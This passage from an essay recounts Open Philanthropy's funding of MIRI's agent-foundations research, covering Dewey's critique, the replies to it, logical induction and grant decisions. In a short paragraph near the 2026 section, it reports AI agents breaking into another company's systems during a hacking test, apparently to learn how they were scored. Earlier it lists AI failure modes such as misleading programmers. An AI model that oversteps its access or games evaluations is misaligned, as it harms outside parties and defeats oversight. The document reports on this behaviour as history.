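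Dewey agreed with much of this. He found existing formal models of reasoning unsatisfying, including AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He accepted that some design mistakes would be catastrophic and that some advanced systems would pass a point after which nobody could intervene. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they had a description of how it worked that made them confident it was aligned. He doubted HRAD would provide such a description.

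### Whether HRAD would apply to real systems

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25 percent. He described HRAD as a "complete axiomatic approach", one that would produce a set of axioms fully describing some aspect of reasoning. Researchers would choose the axioms because they or their consequences were intrinsically desirable.

Dewey had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or avoid a problem in an AI system. He considered AIXI and Solomonoff induction very close to HRAD, and neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. He thought this was most likely because the approach was not very promising, though possibly too few people had tried it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker justification than the one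 MIRI offered.

He also expected it to be hard to turn the theory into a working system. Engineers would have to approximate HRAD's ideal methods, and the approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He had not gathered evidence on this. HRAD's concepts might also be a poor fit for real systems. In principle, someone might describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail.

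Dewey especially doubted that HRAD would be useful if advanced AI arrived soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. A large part of his 25 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different, and he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case. He thought attempts to apply complete axiomatic descriptions to real systems were most likely to make him more optimistic. One commenter on his post suggested starting with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo in effect deals with logical uncertainty, because calculating who would win under perfect play takes too much computation. A theory of logical uncertainty might reveal how such a program could go wrong.

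Another commenter questioned whether HRAD had to be complete to be useful. Programmers find it surprisingly hard to write software in which several processes use the same data at once, because the processes may change the data in the wrong order or wait for one another forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state exactly what they want, for example that a process which asks for a resource will eventually get it. It does not cover memory use or screen design, but it makes one difficult part of the job much easier. HRAD might do the same for part of an AI system. If so, Dewey set the standard too high by looking for complete descriptions, although his failure to find practical successes would still count against the approach.

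### Few advocates among AI researchers

HRAD had won fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. He thought a reasonable number of outsiders would recognise good basic science even in an unfamiliar style, and that research applicable to current systems would interest the people who built them. His main evidence was the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, whom he considered among the outsiders best qualified to judge MIRI's work.

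MIRI's distance from academia and its unusual way of writing could explain some of the indifference, but Dewey doubted they explained most of it. The 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised the work, so they did not seem to have dismissed MIRI without considering its ideas. AI researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI had proposed. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, were working on corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

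Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI had significantly advanced philosophical decision theory, based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. Yet the work had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected if it were very promising. He still believed it was good, and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for its reception. He thought the same might be true of HRAD's reception among AI researchers.

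He rejected the parallel because the experts who had looked closely had reached different conclusions. The philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, whereas the technical advisors who had spent time on HRAD generally did not think well of that work. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on the views of a handful of people in each group. Dewey believed that the decision theory, which was part of HRAD, was very good philosophy, but he doubted that the programme as a whole would make AI safer.

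A commenter who worked in machine learning thought the indifference of AI researchers showed little, since most of them had never come across HRAD. Philosophers would naturally be more receptive because decision theory was already an established subject in their field. Another commenter worried that all four advisors had a machine-learning background or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly sceptical people before its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. His view is therefore unlikely to come from ignorance, but the advisors as a group could still have had a blind spot.

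### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey was also about 75 percent confident that other research looked more promising than HRAD. He mainly had in mind an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on Christiano's writing. In ordinary machine learning, developers train a system to approximate something, such as a policy that earns the most reward, and the system acquires its way of making decisions in the process. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning directly, so that it matched what people demonstrated or approved of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

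A system trained this way could pick up the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they are unsure which theory of knowledge or decision-making is correct. Developers could also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond by acting more cautiously and consulting people more. Dewey did not think these tasks were many orders of magnitude harder than the tasks AI systems could already learn.

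The imitation would not have to be perfect. Christiano had argued that even a system with a very vague understanding of people could guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system with a roughly right picture of human preferences would ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would lead to good results over time. He compared the behaviours that were good enough to a huge crater around the right one, and said developers only had to land in the crater.

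Dewey expected this approach to handle surprises better than HRAD, because researchers would not have to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. If the lack of a theory turned out to be dangerous, he thought some informative failures would probably occur before AI became extremely powerful. Researchers who were thinking about alignment could then recognise the need for something like HRAD. He was fairly sure, though, that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, without earlier warning.

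Dewey had three reasons for not going above 75 percent. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to align than formally specified ones in a system far more powerful than a person. Some part of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for reliability. He might also have missed something, because very little work had been done on the subject.

### From 20 percent to 10 percent

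| What Dewey was judging | His credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI | About 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Other research, chiefly learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD | About 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, given a reasonable amount of other alignment research | About 10% |

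Dewey reached 20 percent by considering HRAD's doubtful applicability and its lack of advocates. He then lowered this to 10 percent, the figure he considered relevant to decisions, because researchers would also be pursuing other approaches, which might leave little for HRAD to add.

Dewey's numbers are judgements, and he did not calculate one from another. If learning to reason from humans had a 75 percent chance of success, independent of whether HRAD applied, and its success would make HRAD useless, then HRAD would have a 20% × 25% = 5% chance of being very helpful, half of Dewey's figure. The gap may arise because the chances are related. If advanced AI is very different from current systems, learning from humans may be harder and HRAD may be more useful.

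Dewey's estimate was also higher because he respected MIRI's staff. Some of them were much more optimistic about HRAD than he was, and he considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI. He thought there was more than a 1 percent chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

The 10 percent is also conditional on HRAD reaching a high level of maturity. Dewey did not estimate the chance that it would mature in time, or how much a particular grant would raise that chance. A funder would need both estimates to work out what a grant to MIRI was worth.

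### How much HRAD to support

To reach a funding decision, Dewey considered three factors besides his credence. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from field-building, which meant increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. He thought HRAD was significantly less useful for this because few AI researchers were interested in it.

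Replaceability counted in HRAD's favour. Other funders and AI researchers were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other kinds of alignment work, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a large difference if HRAD turned out to be important. MIRI could also expand its programme as soon as it had the funds. Most other technical safety work was not short of money in the same way, and supporting it took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

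Dewey concluded that he was much more enthusiastic about funding other technical safety work than HRAD, but was excited to support at least some HRAD. He wanted enough of it to continue that people could learn whether it could apply to advanced AI, other researchers could encounter it and perhaps become advocates, and its importance could become clear if he had underestimated it. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for this. He was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand MIRI's capacity for HRAD.

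This is a good argument for continuing HRAD, but a weaker one for thinking MIRI was already the right size. A commenter called Eli suspected that Dewey would have said much the same if MIRI had been half or twice as big. Eli thought that if a subject had a 10 percent chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe, as many people as were available should work on it. Another commenter argued that Good Ventures should aggressively pursue every decent opportunity in AI safety, because it seemed wealthy and good opportunities were scarce. Both arguments are strong if money is the only consideration. But Dewey was also considering where to direct researchers, and someone who went into HRAD would not be available for the work he thought more promising.

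### Soares's reply

Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's four steps were a decent summary of why MIRI prioritized HRAD, but that he would have changed the third. He was concerned about decisions that look small early in the design process but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the choice, made in the early 1970s, to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws.

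He did not think the code for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, had to be free of bugs or proven safe. If a design had a serious flaw, he expected that the system most likely would not work at all. Or it might be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it, but could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. This position is more moderate than the one in Dewey's summary, where minor mistakes were likely to lead to catastrophe.

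Soares also put less emphasis on unforeseen problems. MIRI expected several kinds of failure. A system might find extreme solutions its designers had not considered. Its goal might match the intended one while it was weak and diverge as it became more capable. It might also have an incentive to mislead its programmers. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because every system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with it, not to prevent any one of these failures. When someone objected that this did not sound like research guided by failures, Soares answered that he expected HRAD to help "in a gestalt way" with many of them. This clarified MIRI's motivation but made HRAD harder to test, since success or failure in preventing any particular problem would be little evidence for or against it.

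Soares had a better answer to Dewey's complaint about precedents. He thought AIXI's influence was limited partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He saw better examples of useful theory in the work of Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes, and in Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. Machine-learning researchers often use Bayesian probability to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. These examples show that abstract theory can help people build AI systems, but they are weaker evidence that HRAD in particular would make those systems safe.

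A commenter named Tobias thought a principled theory would be more valuable if AI became powerful suddenly, because developers might have only one chance to get the design right. If progress was gradual, they could test systems, see warning signs and correct problems as they arose. Dewey replied that he was not ready to concede that HRAD was the more principled approach. He thought the approaches differed in which behaviour developers specified by hand and which they set the system up to learn. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would create more risk.

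### Whether Christiano's approach had been examined enough

Dewey's 10 percent depended heavily on his optimism about Christiano's approach. One commenter thought that approach might look better than MIRI's only because it had received less criticism. The commenter estimated that MIRI's approach had been discussed online at least ten times as much, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on his approach. Various people had apparently examined it without writing down their objections, so each might have found a single flaw and thought it tolerable, unaware of what the others had found. The commenter considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to value MIRI's work less because of it.

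In the same discussion, Christiano agreed with the basic point but said his approach was also much more concrete. He was already writing code that people could criticise. He expected further problems to emerge, but not necessarily more than in MIRI's approach.

Christiano also argued that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same difficulties as his own approach. In his view, Solomonoff induction and logical induction have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning. Both MIRI and Christiano had to break reasoning into smaller steps, although MIRI needed steps that a computer could carry out and Christiano needed steps that a person could. Both would also have to define what people would want after careful reflection. Christiano took this as a reason to work on the shared problems before decision theory or logical uncertainty.

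The commenter accepted some of this, but thought that breaking up reasoning was a different problem in each case. MIRI hoped to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power and improve its own code. Christiano hoped to organise many copies of a short-lived human reasoner so that they could safely do more together. His approach also faced a competition problem, because if human overseers forbade their AI to use dangerous techniques, a less careful developer might build a more powerful system. Christiano said that he would prefer a safe system that could compete with unsafe ones, but that his approach did not strictly require this.

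Dewey replied that the difference in scrutiny was much smaller for the reasons to expect each approach to work. Christiano was the only person arguing for his approach, yet Dewey found his arguments more solid and much easier to understand. After all his conversations with MIRI, Dewey still struggled to understand any case for HRAD more detailed than the four steps. The commenter suspected that Christiano's case seemed simple because nobody had yet forced him to complicate it. Neither of them could settle this in 2017, so the 75 percent figure is less well supported than the rest of Dewey's argument.

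### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the difficulty was that people defended HRAD for different reasons. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, tried to separate those reasons and identify what someone would have to believe to reject each one. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, developed this into four cases:

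- **Incidental utility:** HRAD improves the understanding of some topics relevant to safety, without necessarily being the most important research.
- **Deconfusion:** people must become less confused about reasoning and agency before they can align advanced AI, even if they never find an exact theory.
- **Precise specification:** HRAD will produce a theory exact enough for people to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
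- **Prediction:** HRAD will produce a theory that can predict roughly how any agent will behave, including one built by methods nobody understands well.

The precise specification case requires a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one advanced system to their satisfaction, whereas the prediction case requires a theory that lets them do this for every system.

Rice and Manheim combined the last three cases into a single condition for making HRAD a top priority. With letters for the separate claims, it is:

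M and not L and (D or (T and U) or P)

M means that AI safety matters, and L means that research on machine learning safety is promising. D means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align AI. T means that people can find a precise theory, U means that they could use it for alignment, and P means that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

According to Rice and Manheim, Dewey's main objection was that he doubted even a complete theory would apply to practical systems. Other critics denied that the theory could become precise enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support a long chain of reasoning from HRAD to machine learning and from there to AGI. MIRI's staff had mostly argued that the work was useful for reducing confusion, and so had Soares in his reply to Dewey. Dewey and MIRI were therefore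 partly arguing about different things, because becoming less confused could be useful even if a complete theory failed.

Dewey also believed L, so his argument did not depend on U alone. Anyone who believes L must reject the whole condition, whatever they think of the terms in brackets. The condition also does not cover the much weaker case from incidental utility, which was enough for Dewey to justify some support for HRAD. He and MIRI probably disagreed most, in practice, about the alternatives. Dewey suspected this, and wrote that he was not sure how far he and MIRI disagreed about whether HRAD would apply to early advanced AI.

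### The forecasts in 2026

Deep learning produced the leading AI systems of 2026. Most of the best known are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, and developers routinely train them further on people's judgements of their answers. It now looks more likely than it did in 2016 that deep learning will lead to transformative AI by about 2036, and Open Philanthropy's advisors had thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help in that case. By Dewey's reasoning, his 25 percent estimate should now be lower, because much of it came from the chance that advanced AI would not resemble the systems of 2017.

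Some people who value agent foundations agree that it has little to do with current AI. Richard Ngo, who once worked at DeepMind and now does agent foundations research, published *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, in August 2026. In the discussion of the piece, an early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy that doesn't have much connection to aligning the AIs now in development. Another participant thought events had resoundingly vindicated the outlook of Amodei and Christiano.

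Ngo accepted part of that. He agreed that events had supported the forecast, made by Christiano and others, that people could reach AGI by extending existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But the forecast had also become a research strategy, and he did not think its accuracy showed that the strategy worked. HRAD's defenders can add that Dewey's 10 percent figure applied to a mature theory, which does not yet exist. One commenter noted that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to looking for a physics-like theory of intelligence, while enormous effort had gone into deep learning.

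Developers' use of human feedback supports Dewey's belief that learning from people would suit the AI systems that came next. It is weaker evidence for the approach he described, in which people approve of the reasoning itself, because a person who rates a finished answer does not necessarily check the steps that led to it.

Opinions about the results differ widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. But Transformer considers some of the biggest problems far from solved. *How hard a problem is alignment?* is also fairly hopeful about language models, but estimates that researchers have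 done only about 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work.

Developers still report serious misbehaviour. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and concluded that the agents had apparently done it mainly to understand how the test was scored. Soares can claim that this resembles the extreme, unintended solutions he warned about, and Dewey that it is the kind of early, informative failure he expected. The incident does not show whether a better theory of reasoning would have prevented it.

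Ngo also criticized how Dewey had turned his views into a funding recommendation. According to Ngo, Dewey's main reason for not giving MIRI much money was that HRAD had little support among AI researchers and so would attract few new people to the field. Ngo thought this meant deferring to people who did not yet take the risks of AGI seriously. He argued that the decision to keep MIRI near its existing size turned it into a small niche while the rest of the field grew explosively. Ngo acknowledged that readers could see him as arguing for his own line of work, but he had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety.

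His criticism fits the field-building argument, which made HRAD's value depend partly on its popularity. It is less fair to the 10 percent figure, because the researchers whose judgement mattered most to Dewey were the technical advisors, and they took the risks seriously. Dewey had also called MIRI's size about right for finding out whether HRAD was more important than it seemed.

Yudkowsky made a broader complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, where he said he believed that Open Philanthropy's funding had been controlled by badly reasoned estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. A higher estimate of the danger would have strengthened the case for funding alignment research in general. But an earlier estimated arrival date would have made Dewey less optimistic about HRAD, which he thought was less likely to apply to AI that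 arrived soon.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since the early years of MIRI's research, doubted that more money would have gone only to theory. He told Ngo that a larger grant in 2016 would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still planned this in 2016. Dai pointed to a plan from around 2013, which he could not remember MIRI clearly retracting, and to a former MIRI researcher who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo replied that the plan began with solving agent foundations, so it would have done little harm if it failed at that stage. Dewey had discussed only money for HRAD, but general support would have let MIRI decide how to spend the money.

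## The 2017 grant of $3.75 million

In October 2017, fourteen months after the first grant, Open Philanthropy recommended a second, of $3.75 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. This raised annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. MIRI called the grant by far the largest contribution it had received.

Open Philanthropy increased its support well before its planned in-depth reassessment, and its advisors' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had by then written up.

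### Prices for mathematical statements

Within weeks of the first grant, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) set out the method in full. The method gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises them as computation proceeds. The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 percent. Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share in φ on day n.

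A theorem prover runs in the background and adds to a list of proven statements each day. It is slow, and good prices should reflect what it will eventually prove before it does. The traders are computer programs that read the prices so far each day and place orders to buy or sell shares. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

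Whether a trader exploits the market depends on how much its holdings could be worth. On day n, some ways of labelling every statement true or false are compatible with the statements proven so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each of these labellings gives the trader's cash and shares a value. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all compatible labellings, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

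Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader has spent $5 and could never have lost more than that. From then on, it pays 50 cents a day for something worth $1. Its profit grows without limit, so this market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover lists "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling of statements as true or false. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. It explains that a market that paid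 out only on proofs would just predict which statements are provable.

The logical induction criterion relaxes the standard set by an older argument for probability theory, which says that a bookmaker can take money from anyone whose probabilities break the theory's rules. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the older standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing power, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Logical induction requires protection only against betting strategies that a program can compute efficiently.

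### A digit of pi

Let φₙ be the claim that a particular digit of pi is 7, where the digit's position grows so quickly with n that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient method can pick out a group of them with a different proportion of 7s.

If the market keeps pricing these claims at 30 cents, a trader can sell shares in them. For every 100 shares it collects $30 and later pays out about $10, a profit of about $20. It can limit its losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones. If the price is 4 cents, a trader can buy instead, paying $4 for 100 shares that return about $10. At a price of p dollars, a seller makes p − 0.10 per share on average and a buyer makes 0.10 − p. Only a price of 10 cents leaves nothing for either of them, so a logical inductor must satisfy:

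Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.10 as n grows

The price of each claim moves to 0 or 1 later, when the theorem prover works out the digit.

The prices of the ten possible values of one digit must also be consistent. If they added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share in each, collect $1.20 and owe only $1, because exactly one of the claims is true. The total therefore approaches $1 long before anyone knows the digit. Logical induction combines the two abilities that MIRI's earlier papers had achieved only separately.

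Similar arguments give many other results. A price that swung between 40 and 60 cents forever would let a trader buy low and sell high each time, so every price must settle. A logical inductor can also learn that a program only outputs 0, 1 or 2, even if no general proof exists and the program takes far too long to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

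Garrabrant and colleagues had collected twelve properties that earlier writers thought a good reasoner should have. They explain that they designed the method to meet only two of these: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. The other ten followed from those two. This result is much stronger than that of either earlier paper.

### The algorithm and its limits

Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that satisfies the definition. It combines traders from a list of all efficiently computable traders into one trading firm. On day n the firm includes the first n traders, each with a limited budget, and traders further down the list get less weight. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no money. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. Because the algorithm prevents the firm from exploiting the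 market, no trader on the list can exploit it either.

Suitable prices exist because a trader's orders are not allowed to jump when a price changes slightly. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do nothing at some price in between. Without this rule, no price would work for the statement "This statement's price is below 50 cents." Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would be false.

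Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not select which questions to work on. They did not specify its running time, which depends heavily on the order in which the traders are listed. Most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually, so the prices of the claims about pi could be badly wrong for a very long time.

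No design can fully remove that last problem. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for logical inductors over any theory able to describe computer programs: no computable formula gives a deadline by which the price of a provable statement will come close to $1. Such a formula would let a computer decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. One of the 2016 reviewers had suspected a similar weakness in *Inductive Coherence*. Logical induction was a large advance in the theory of reasoning with limited computing power, but engineers could not use it directly in an AI system.

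### The two published reasons

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support sooner than expected. The first was the review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and the machine learning community generally considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fit this description comparably well and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

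Open Philanthropy would not generally have made a comparable grant to a laboratory based on such a review alone. But its reasons for the first grant still applied, and the review was directly relevant to its earlier difficulty in judging the technical quality of MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy concluded only that there was now a "much more robust" case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other AI safety research. It did not say how large a nontrivial chance was. Dewey's 10 percent is the nearest available figure, but it was his own estimate for a mature theory.

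The review also does not clearly resolve the doubt about relevance. Open Philanthropy had asked its 2016 reviewers separately about the quality of the mathematics and its value for safety, but it did not say how the new reviewer judged the value for safety. The review fits the 2016 renewal conditions only loosely, since logical induction was not part of the machine-learning agenda and any stronger case for its relevance remained private.

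The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about how a large grant would look. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, and a large one to MIRI might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By late 2017 it had made several more. This removed a reason to keep the grant small, but it was not evidence that the research was good.

The amount itself followed from Open Philanthropy's new aim of paying for about half of MIRI's budget.

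### How a small chance can justify a grant

In 2016, Open Philanthropy described its general approach as "hits-based giving", in which many grants may fail as long as a few have very large effects. This approach can favour a project that most advisors doubt.

Suppose a foundation is considering a $4 million grant to an obscure research group. Four of its five advisors think there is a 1 percent chance that the grant will lead to a breakthrough, and the fifth thinks there is a 10 percent chance. If the foundation gives their opinions equal weight, its own estimate is:

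(4 × 1% + 10%) ÷ 5 = 2.8%

The foundation values the breakthrough at $1 billion, so the expected value of the grant is 2.8% × $1 billion = $28 million. The foundation could instead spend the $4 million on a safer project with a 50% chance of producing something worth $20 million, for an expected value of $10 million. The advisors would reject the obscure group by four votes to one, but on these numbers funding it is the better choice. If the fifth advisor had agreed with the others, the two projects would have been equally good.

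The answer depends just as much on the $1 billion payoff, which the advisors have not checked. If the breakthrough is worth $100 million, the expected value falls to $2.8 million and the grant is not worth its cost. In AI safety, the payoff is a reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. A funder can make almost any neglected project look worthwhile by assuming a large enough payoff. It is also hard to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. Open Philanthropy published neither a probability nor a payoff for the 2017 grant, so outsiders could not repeat its calculation, if it made one.

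How much weight the enthusiastic advisor's praise deserves also depends on how the foundation found the advisor. Suppose the foundation initially thinks a line of research has a 10 percent chance of being good, and suppose outstanding researchers praise good work of this kind 30 percent of the time and bad work 5 percent of the time. If the foundation picks one of these researchers at random and that researcher praises the work, the chance that the work is good rises to 40 percent.

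Now suppose the foundation learns only that at least one of twenty such researchers would praise the work. This is almost certain if the work is good, but if the work is bad the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so the foundation's 10 percent estimate should rise only to about 15 percent. If it also learns that the other nineteen read the work and were unimpressed, its estimate should fall well below 10 percent.

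Open Philanthropy had evidently looked for someone like its reviewer before, but it did not publish how many people it had asked or how it found this one. None of the 2016 outside reviewers had seen logical induction, so their reviews do not count as nineteen failed attempts to find such a person. The paper was new and better than the work they had judged, so a more favourable opinion was not surprising. Open Philanthropy had treated the lack of an enthusiastic, highly qualified outsider as a point against MIRI, and it reasonably dropped that point once it found one. How much further the review should have changed its view of MIRI depends on information it kept private.

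### Objections to relying on one anonymous review

A philosopher of science named Dunja criticized the grant in 2018, in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. She noted that the grant was more than seven times as large as the first but came with a far shorter explanation. It was also more than twice the size of a European Research Council starting grant (about €1.5 million), which she later said would usually fund a team of five for five years. The full paper on logical induction had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

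She asked Open Philanthropy for its criteria. Staff replied that the assessment "was based largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning", and that they did not have permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's identity. In its public explanation, Open Philanthropy gave the review less weight, treating it as one consideration added to an existing case.

Dunja objected that outsiders could not read the argument, which she thought Open Philanthropy could have published with identifying details removed. She did not object to anonymity itself, which is normal in peer review. She wanted a panel because a single reviewer might have a bias or a blind spot. She also suggested an open call for proposals, money released in stages as a group met its goals, and perhaps two competing groups instead of one.

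In the discussion, a commenter called Benito defended the grant. He thought the long explanation from 2016 still contained most of the reasons, and the short one only listed what had changed. He pointed out that annual support had grown 2.5-fold, not sevenfold. He doubted that a useful panel existed, because researchers did not yet agree on what the problems of AI alignment were. Machine learning experts, he thought, were better at judging the near-term practicality of ordinary research. He also thought an open call would encourage existing teams to relabel their current work.

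The argument about experts also weakens the case for the grant, because Open Philanthropy had stressed the reviewer's reputation in machine learning. If that reputation is little evidence that someone can judge MIRI's work, the review deserves less weight. Dunja added that even when researchers in a young field disagree, a funder can still judge a proposal by some standards, such as whether its methods suit its goals.

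Others questioned her view of MIRI's publications. Gregory Lewis, who had been one of MIRI's critics in 2016, pointed out that a shorter version of the logical induction paper had appeared at a respectable conference in 2017. His rough comparison suggested that MIRI produced about as much peer-reviewed technical work per person as Norwegian computer scientists did. Another commenter thought MIRI deserved different treatment because it existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish. This commenter would have asked a trusted, highly knowledgeable researcher whether the effort looked sensible, which is close to what Open Philanthropy did.

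The defenders showed that a funder can reasonably make a grant like this without a panel's approval. They had less to say about transparency. Dunja agreed with one participant's summary of her point, which was that people treated Open Philanthropy's strategy as good without having the information to know whether it was. Benito himself said that a grant from Open Philanthropy, even with its published explanation, was usually not enough to persuade him to donate. A second reviewer's opinion of the same paper, or a summary of the first reviewer's, would have taken little effort and answered much of the criticism.

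### The bet between Lewis and Shulman

The 2017 grant also settled the $1,000 bet that Lewis had made with Carl Shulman, a researcher also in the effective altruism community. Lewis had bet at even odds against a more favourable review, and the loser would donate the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

Lewis conceded, describing himself as "wiser, albeit poorer". Shulman chose MIRI, whose research Lewis had doubted, to receive the $1,000. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed.

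The bet required only an improvement on a very poor evaluation, so Shulman could win it even though Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research. The new evaluation was a single paragraph long, and the reasoning behind it was still confidential.

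## The 2019 and 2020 grants set by committee

Open Philanthropy recommended its next two general support grants to MIRI in 2019 ($2,652,500) and 2020 ($7,703,750). Together they came to $10.36 million, more than two and a half times the 2017 grant, but Open Philanthropy published even less about them. A committee set both amounts by averaging its members' votes. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its new research, so outsiders had less to judge it by.

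### How the committee voted

Open Philanthropy created the Committee for Effective Altruism Support to decide how much to give several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff explained that they had struggled to size grants to these organisations as they grew, and to understand each one well enough to oversee it properly given how much of its funding they provided.

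The members were Open Philanthropy staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations. Open Philanthropy did not name them or say how many there were. The members read materials the organisations had submitted, then met to discuss them and how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then voted by dividing a fixed budget among the grantees, and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the final amounts.

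In the following invented example, five members divide $10 million among three organisations. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Member | Theory group | University centre | Training charity | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **4.0** | **2.8** | **1.2** |

Under majority rule, A, B, C and D would outvote E, and the theory group would get $1 million. Under averaging, it gets $2 million. If the other four had wanted to give the group nothing, a majority would have rejected the grant, but averaging in E's vote would still have given the group $6 million ÷ 5 = $1.2 million. Averaging also limits the power of a lone opponent. If four members vote for $5 million and one votes for nothing, the group gets $4 million, whereas a rule requiring consensus would let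 the opponent block the grant.

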